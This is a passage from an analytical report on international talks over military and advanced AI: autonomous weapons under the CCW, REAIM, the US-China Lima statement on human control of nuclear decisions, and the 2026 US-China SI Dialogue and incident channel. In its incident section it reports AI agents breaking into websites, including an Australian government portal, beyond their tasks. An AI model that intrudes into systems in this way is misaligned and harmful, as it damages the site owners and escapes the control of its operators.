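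The result did not last. According to Khramov, the two sides had exchanged lists of critical infrastructure, and Russia then proposed joint measures to protect it. The United States responded by leaving the talks and closing the channel (TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). He later dated the break to March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Unlike the 1972 naval agreement, the experts' group had no published text requiring meetings, so the United States gave up no formal right by leaving. It also had little reason to share intelligence with Russia while helping to defend Ukraine.

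REvil was attacking again on a smaller scale by the summer of 2022. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, four in October 2024 and four in June 2025, but mainly for trafficking in stolen payment data. The court released the second four because they had already served their time in detention. In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume under the two countries' 1999 treaty on legal assistance if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

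## 2014–2024: the first talks on military AI

Governments first met to discuss military AI in Geneva in May 2014. They discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator deciding on each one. Over the next ten years, those talks and two newer forums produced several texts, but none set a specific limit that the United States, China and Russia all accepted. American and Chinese officials also held one bilateral meeting on AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

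### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. In 2019 the members, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven guiding principles. These confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Governments can accept the principles and still disagree about any particular weapon, as they can with the UN experts' 2013 finding on cyberspace.

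The three powers had different reasons for not going further. Russia argued that existing law was enough. The United States preferred non-binding guidance and already had rules of its own. A Defense Department directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). In 2018 China announced that it supported a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous weapons. But it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started.

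Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. Support fell to 156 states in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and was back at 163 in October 2026. These resolutions can show what a majority wants but cannot create a treaty. In the 2025 resolution, states asked the CCW, which decides by consensus, to finish the work.

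The CCW's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference adopted "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, although it is the first time in twelve years that the members have agreed to produce an instrument.

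### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Other governments sought faster progress outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" that contained little beyond a general commitment to responsible use. At the summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for armed forces to follow international law and to guard against unintended bias, accidents and escalation. Much of this was already American policy, so the declaration required less change from the United States than from some other countries. More than 50 other governments supported it by June 2024, but China declined to sign, according to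 China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

The first version of the Political Declaration also called for human control over every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the revised version of November 2023. Similar wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" that 61 governments endorsed at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and this time the United States did not endorse it either.

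| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Declined | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

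China accepted only the two most general texts. The United States had been the main sponsor of these efforts but changed course under President Trump. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations record lists the United States and Russia among the five. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution's main practical step was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva, but the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

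### One meeting in Geneva

The bilateral talks came out of the Woodside summit of November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and to have their governments discuss the risks of advanced AI. Newspapers had reported that the two leaders would announce a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but they did not. Arranging the governments' first meeting on AI took six months.

It took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The American side had two leaders, Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, lists the agencies that took part:

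- **China:** the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.
- **United States:** the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the meeting was poorly suited to settling anything about weapons.

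Each side described how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation said AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and the UN should lead in governing it. It also protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates wanted Washington to reverse its increasingly tight limits on technology exports, especially advanced chips, and suggested joint research projects instead. The American delegation talked about safety and risk management and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

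The United States and China published separate readouts and no joint statement. Both readouts described the talks as constructive, and each included a complaint about the other side. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed at Woodside. Neither government promised a rule, a notification or a date for another meeting.

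This roughly matched what American officials had told reporters beforehand, which was that they expected no concrete agreement (Global Times, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). Both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, said that the United States wanted to continue and that the two sides could compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) still described further dialogues as planned, but the two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

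### Two explanations for the missing second round

American participants say that they sent technical experts but met diplomats who used the time to protest against chip controls. By their account, the meeting failed because Beijing sent no one who could discuss how AI systems go wrong. The choice of Yang as chair supports this account, because his department of the foreign ministry handles relations with the United States, while another department coordinates the ministry's work on AI. But the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, who deal with AI companies directly. Lists of agencies do not show who spoke or how much they knew.

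Beijing says Washington wanted to talk about safety while holding back China's development. Chinese scholars quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said that American policy treated AI as a field of competition and so undermined any cooperation. They could point to a Reuters report, published days before the meeting, that the Biden administration was considering restricting access to the most advanced American AI models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a milder version of this argument in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. She writes that treating every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss makes cooperation on safety hardest when both sides most need it.

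According to both accounts, the Chinese delegation raised export controls, and the American delegation had not come to bargain over them. Washington regarded the controls as a separate matter of national security, while Beijing regarded them as the largest AI problem between the two countries. The American and Soviet delegations at the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958 had also come to discuss different subjects. The American election was probably another reason the talks stopped after Geneva. It was less than six months away, and Chinese officials had little reason to put effort into a process that the next president might drop.

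The Geneva meeting may have had a small indirect benefit. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The Assembly adopted the American resolution in March, before the meeting, so the meeting could have influenced only the American support for China's resolution in July. Both resolutions dealt with civilian AI and were non-binding.

### The unofficial talks behind the Lima statement

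Unofficial talks continued while the official ones lapsed. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, began a Track Two dialogue on AI and security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on terminology. Terminology matters because two governments can sign a sentence about "human control" in English and Chinese and still mean different things by it.

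Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track Two talks on military AI, credits such meetings with the Lima statement. He told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report that KPBS republished, that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Shanahan has an obvious interest in the success of talks he joined. Beijing could also have learned of the idea without a private channel, because the United States had published its own policy of human control in 2022, and Britain and France had adopted similar language.

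Track Two participants could more plausibly have helped by finding out which words Beijing would accept. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which had a longer formula about nuclear decisions, but accepted a shorter one in Lima two months later. It may have rejected the blueprint for other reasons, and no public record shows how the Lima wording passed from experts to officials. Shanahan's account of the preparation is therefore credible, but there is no proof that this preparation led to the result.

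### The words of the statement and what they leave out

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government's summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported. The commitment is political at most, because the two presidents did not sign a document and it consists only of matching sentences in two official summaries.

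The older British and French commitment covers more. It promises human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). "Informing" takes in the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" takes in what happens after the order. The Lima sentence covers only the decision between them. It therefore leaves several uses of AI undefined:

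- **Early warning.** Software could combine satellite and radar data and report that missiles are on their way. A president with ten minutes to respond might have no independent way of checking the report. A human would still make the decision, but on the basis of the software's judgement.
- **Decision support.** A program could compare possible responses and recommend one. The statement does not limit how many options it may remove before a human sees the list.
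- **Targeting.** AI could choose which sites each weapon would hit, or update those choices as mobile missiles move. The decision to use nuclear weapons could remain human while the machine determined much of what that decision meant.
- **Execution.** Automated systems could pass on a launch order or redirect it around damaged communication lines. An error there could alter an order that a human had given correctly.
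- **Other weapons.** AI could help ordinary missiles or cyberattacks find and disable the other side's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its weapons in this way might use them early.

The term "human control" is also undefined. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to former officers, it could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. The crew would have had little information beyond what the system gave them. The Lima sentence does not clearly exclude such an arrangement.

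Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that governments have to manage whole systems of people and machines, not just who controls "the button", because AI is entering nuclear systems at many points at once. Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide nuclear systems and decisions into separate steps, identify the risk at each step and look for limits both can accept. He also wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons, starting in Track Two talks because the definitions remain unsettled.

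Specialists have already read more into the statement than its wording supports. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. Sun writes that it keeps nuclear weapons under human control at all times and calls it a "clear red line". An AI program that analyses early-warning data would break the agreement as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, but not as it is actually worded. American and Chinese officials could disagree about such a program, and they would have no agreed text or regular meeting to help them settle the question.

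### Whether Lima changed anything

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He said it showed how they could manage risk responsibly despite their competition, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. He also called it an important first step, WUTC (2024) reported. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, singled out the nuclear sentence as the notable development and found that the rest of the American readout largely repeated the one from Woodside.

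The Lima commitment was new mainly for China. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons, so at Lima it repeated part of a broader promise. China had not said this before, but it has long kept its nuclear forces under strict political control. Agreeing required almost no concession from either government, since nothing public suggests that either had planned to let software order a launch.

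The best argument for the statement is that it may influence future conduct. China is building the means to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads land. That would leave its leaders much less time and could make automation more attractive. A government that had publicly accepted human control would then have to explain a change of policy to other governments and perhaps to its own officers. Simmons and Hopkins found such an effect for promises about payment restrictions, but outsiders could see whether governments kept those promises, whereas they cannot easily see what the software in a nuclear command system does. Before Lima, China-US Focus pointed out that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

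By the standards used for the earlier cases, the Lima statement has so far been symbolic. It names one forbidden act, but other governments would probably learn of a breach only if the offender announced it. It imposes no duty to report or consult, and no known programme changed because of it. Neither government has renounced it, even during the trade conflict of 2025, but this is a weak test because the statement requires no action. It did give later negotiators a starting point, and Trump and Xi returned to military AI at Shenzhen in November 2026.

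### The vote on AI in nuclear command

The General Assembly took up the subject the following year. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the nuclear powers' votes:

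| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Against | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. It takes note of the Lima statement and of the British and French policy, but goes further than both. It demands human control and oversight of the entire command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put these requirements into practice and that rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Those states would then voluntarily tell "relevant forums" how they were doing this, as far as national security allowed.

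The votes do not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France voted against a resolution that approvingly cites their own promise of human control. They could support that principle and still object to a demand from the Assembly, to the resolution's language on eliminating nuclear weapons or to publishing details of their command systems. The American vote also fits Washington's wider opposition to international rules on AI. China's abstention is harder to interpret, because the resolution recognised its statement at Lima but asked for the openness about nuclear forces that Beijing usually refuses.

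Several nuclear powers will affirm that a human must take the final decision, but none voted to accept scrutiny of the systems that inform it. India repeated this pattern in October 2026. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, its delegate told the UN that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, ten months after India had abstained on the resolution. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

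## 2025–2026: the US-China dialogue on advanced AI

The United States and China did not resume talks devoted to AI until 2026, two years after the meeting in Geneva. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They met three more times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In September they agreed to set up the SI Dialogue and a channel for incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how the channel would work, and no written statement records the military understanding.

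| 2026 | Occasion | What it added on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A dialogue between the governments | Remarks by officials |
| 20–21 September | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York | An American proposal to report serious incidents | Remarks to reporters and a Chinese readout |
| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | The SI Dialogue and the incident channel | Two separate lists of outcomes |
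| 10 November | Bessent's speech in New York | A plan to compare ways of testing models | American speech |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Television interview |

### What Mythos changed

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, dates the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. An attacker can exploit such a flaw until someone repairs it, so a model that finds flaws quickly is as useful for breaking into computers as for protecting them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems first. The group grew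 to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

Both governments now had a reason to talk. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, and they would face attacks from models like Mythos without having had early help fixing its flaws. Washington had to consider what would happen when Chinese companies caught up. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Criminals anywhere could therefore obtain a Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos. The two governments could discuss this danger without accusing each other.

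Mythos also gave Washington a reason to keep its technology from China. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander call Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy.

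The talks had other causes besides fear of hacking. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The talks were also part of a wider effort to steady relations after the 2025 trade war. The Chinese list of eight outcomes from the Washington summit includes tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas.

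Trump came to support guardrails slowly and only in part. Days before that summit, he wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Khaleej Times reported. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that officials were already discussing safeguards while the president publicly rejected them. In Shenzhen in November, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. But on 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails", WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported. He gave no details or date.

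### From Beijing to New York

The two sides described the May agreement differently from the start. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors" such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". A dialogue requires only that officials meet, whereas a protocol would contain procedures that they could follow or ignore.

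The first session took place four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said that American export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the discussion, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

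Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had met in Geneva in 2024. The ministry's wording also shows that Beijing had placed AI inside the eighth round of tariff talks.

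On 21 September, China had not publicly answered the American proposal, but by 26 September it had agreed to a channel. The summit probably explains the speed. Both presidents wanted results to announce, and a channel with no published rules was easy to agree on.

### Two lists from Washington

The presidents issued no joint statement on AI in Washington. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Chinese state media published Beijing's list of outcomes the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one, each three sentences long.

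| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

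The close match means that both governments have publicly promised the same two things. These promises are political commitments under the definitions used here.

The two governments disagree most clearly about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own text kept the older term. The Trump administration uses "SI" to mean AI in general, but many specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending a message could therefore argue that an ordinary program had not caused an "SI incident".

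According to Beijing's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had said they would speed up this work. Neither list connects the memorandum with the AI channel, although a malfunctioning military system could plausibly require both.

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. He said China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Washington opposes UN rules on AI, so the two governments have different aims, but they can still talk to each other in the meantime.

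### The session due in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for checking advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He said the dialogue would also help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He warned against having illusions about the differences between the two countries.

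The plan to compare tests went beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. Comparing tests would be useful even without a new rule, because a government could improve its own tests by learning how the other side tests models for hacking ability. But it was the Americans who expected this, and the Chinese list contains nothing like it.

It is less clear whether the session promised for November took place. The Korea Times suggested that the fact sheet's "next exchange" meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two sides met the deadline on 19 November, but the presidents had about an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they can hardly have compared testing methods. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported instead that the two governments had scheduled a separate session for 27 November. Officials had been settling the agenda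 and participants in person and online, again within the trade consultations. As of early December, there is no confirmation that this session took place.

A delay of a few weeks would not mean much by itself, since the American-Soviet agreement on crisis centres came 22 months after the summit that commissioned it. But the November session was the only commitment in either text with a date, so it was the only one whose breach outsiders could have recognised.

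### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about AI in war. He put it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
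- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, including those of a ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than its crew can react. The second does not cover such systems, since one shot is not a major action. The third applies only to the launch of an operation, so AI could choose the targets once a commander had started it. All three refer to human involvement, which is less than control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may not be able to judge whether the list is right.

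Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than an adversary. He also pointed out that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and such scenarios would help negotiators decide where a limit is needed.

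The Chinese readout contains none of Bessent's three versions. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His wording covers both civilian and military AI, and he had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks, whereas the three-power nuclear declaration of the same day has a written text.

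Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since nothing he described conflicts with China's public position and Xi had little reason to object to a principle he could interpret as he liked. But Beijing could depart from the understanding without contradicting anything it has published. The understanding Bessent described covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because both governments published matching sentences at Lima. For now the understanding is symbolic. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored.

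### One incident, step by step

OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche used the case to argue for a US-China line for such incidents. If such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

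The actual incident would probably not have qualified, because the victim was Australia. The Chinese government might still have wanted to hear about it, since agents that break into an Australian website could also break into a Chinese one. Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese province.

American officials would first have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough. In New York, the United States proposed a threshold of national security events. A hacked power grid would clearly meet it, but a hacked portal that holds mostly public data might not. Chinese officials could judge the break-in differently, especially if they did not know what else the agents had reached. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,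 found it just as unclear what each side would have to report.

The US government could send a warning only once it knew of the break-in, and OpenAI would probably know first. Six American companies, including OpenAI, have signed an accord with the Trump administration on controlling their models. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to announce a process for internal controls by the end of the month, partly to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The other milestones concern board reviews and outside auditors. A company could meet all the milestones without telling the government about an incident in time for a warning. Neither government has named the office that would operate its end of the channel.

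Timing would be just as uncertain. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly, but he did not say how promptly. A missile launch notice can go out 24 hours ahead because the sender has planned the launch. Officials can't give advance notice of an AI agent's unplanned break-in to a foreign government's website, so a deadline could start only when they learn of it. If Chinese investigators found the intrusion first and traced it to American servers, a message from Washington two days later would look like an excuse.

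A useful message would specify which system was responsible, what its operators had asked it to do, which Chinese computers it had entered and whether it was still running. It would describe the traces the agents left, so that Chinese technicians could look for them elsewhere. OpenAI might object that this would expose how its product works. American intelligence agencies might object even more strongly, because the message could reveal a software flaw that China could use. No public document sets out what the sender must include and may withhold.

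Finally, China would have no stated duty to reply. It could acknowledge the message, ask questions, publicly accuse the United States or say nothing, and none of these would break the agreement as the two governments have described it.

The channel suits this kind of incident better than the cyber line suited the election hacking of 2016, which Russia's government had ordered. In the OpenAI case, the US government had not ordered anything and would want to explain what had happened. But a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. Beijing would be more likely to believe the American explanation if earlier American messages had proved accurate, which is a reason to use the channel for minor incidents before a major one happens.

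Officials could still fill all these gaps. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism. That is weaker than the September texts' promise to establish a channel, and it suggests that the detailed work had barely begun.

### The chip rule and the officials in charge

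On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Existing controls restricted sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. Beijing said the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side complained mainly about chip controls. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and the published Chinese readout covered AI safety without mentioning chips. This is modest evidence that the two governments can keep the subjects apart, as Greer had insisted in New York. But Beijing had other reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a spiral of further controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for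 doing so, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, Xi held back to protect his relationship with Trump, and the AI dialogue benefited only incidentally.

Another dispute that week was over who should set the rules for AI. The United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. When asked on 16 November whether this would affect the summit, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

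The choice of Bessent and He to lead the dialogue has clear advantages. Both have their president's confidence and can get a decision from him quickly. Their trade talks had already reached an eighth round when they took up AI, so they do not have to build a new relationship. Military officers and arms control diplomats, by contrast, have often had their US-China meetings suspended over Taiwan.

The choice also ties AI to the trade talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two sides fail to extend it, the officials in charge of AI safety will also be announcing tariffs, and the AI dialogue could stop along with the trade talks.

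Bessent has a further conflict of roles. His department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that Commerce issued, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. On 20 November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A Chinese official who reported an incident involving a Chinese model would give Bessent another argument for restricting China's access to chips. American officials do not face the same risk, because China has no comparable hold over American AI development, though it controls exports of minerals that chip-makers need. A technical agency with no part in export controls would be a safer recipient for such reports.

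### Exchanging practices or agreeing red lines

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July, before the New York talks, and asked for less than most other specialists. They want officials and technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of risks:

- models that help people carry out cyberattacks
- models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
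- unreliable models, whose false answers or defective code could damage vital infrastructure

The experts would describe how they test for these dangers before releasing a model and how they reduce them. Each government would take precautions because it thought them sensible, whatever the other did, and neither would trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They cite the Lima statement as a model because neither president made his promise conditional on the other's.

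They would also exclude three subjects from the talks: chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to give up open-source releases. China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the United States has encouraged open models at home since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The experts could still discuss how to make open models safer. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the two governments should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

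Triolo agrees that the talks will not be arms control but thinks they could achieve more. He wants a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines, acts that both would treat as unacceptable. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological dangers, autonomous military escalation, model theft and the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that this is more than the next phase can deliver, and that red lines should come only after routine exchanges have restored some trust. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would go further than Triolo, seeking agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries, mainly in China.

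They disagree mostly about order. A parallel exchange has one strong advantage because neither government makes concessions that it could use as leverage. It could also change conduct, for example if Chinese companies adopted an American test because it worked. But it would not produce a working norm, because neither side would have made a promise that the other could see it break. It resembles the expert talks of 1958, which produced a useful technical report and left the hard decisions to governments.

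Triolo's red lines could become working norms, though some of his five subjects are more promising than others. Both governments fear that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, so a rule to warn each other of such a plot would protect both. A ban on model theft is less promising because the United States has the most advanced models and more to lose, so the ban would mainly restrict China, much as the 2015 trade secrets accord did.

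All three specialists agree that the talks need people who understand the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a rumour from the summer that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. Triolo replied that political authority would help only if both delegations also included people with first-hand knowledge of cyber operations, intelligence work and AI laboratories. He Lifeng led the Chinese side instead, but Triolo's point also applies to him and Bessent. The two governments have published too little about their working teams to show whether such experts took part in New York.

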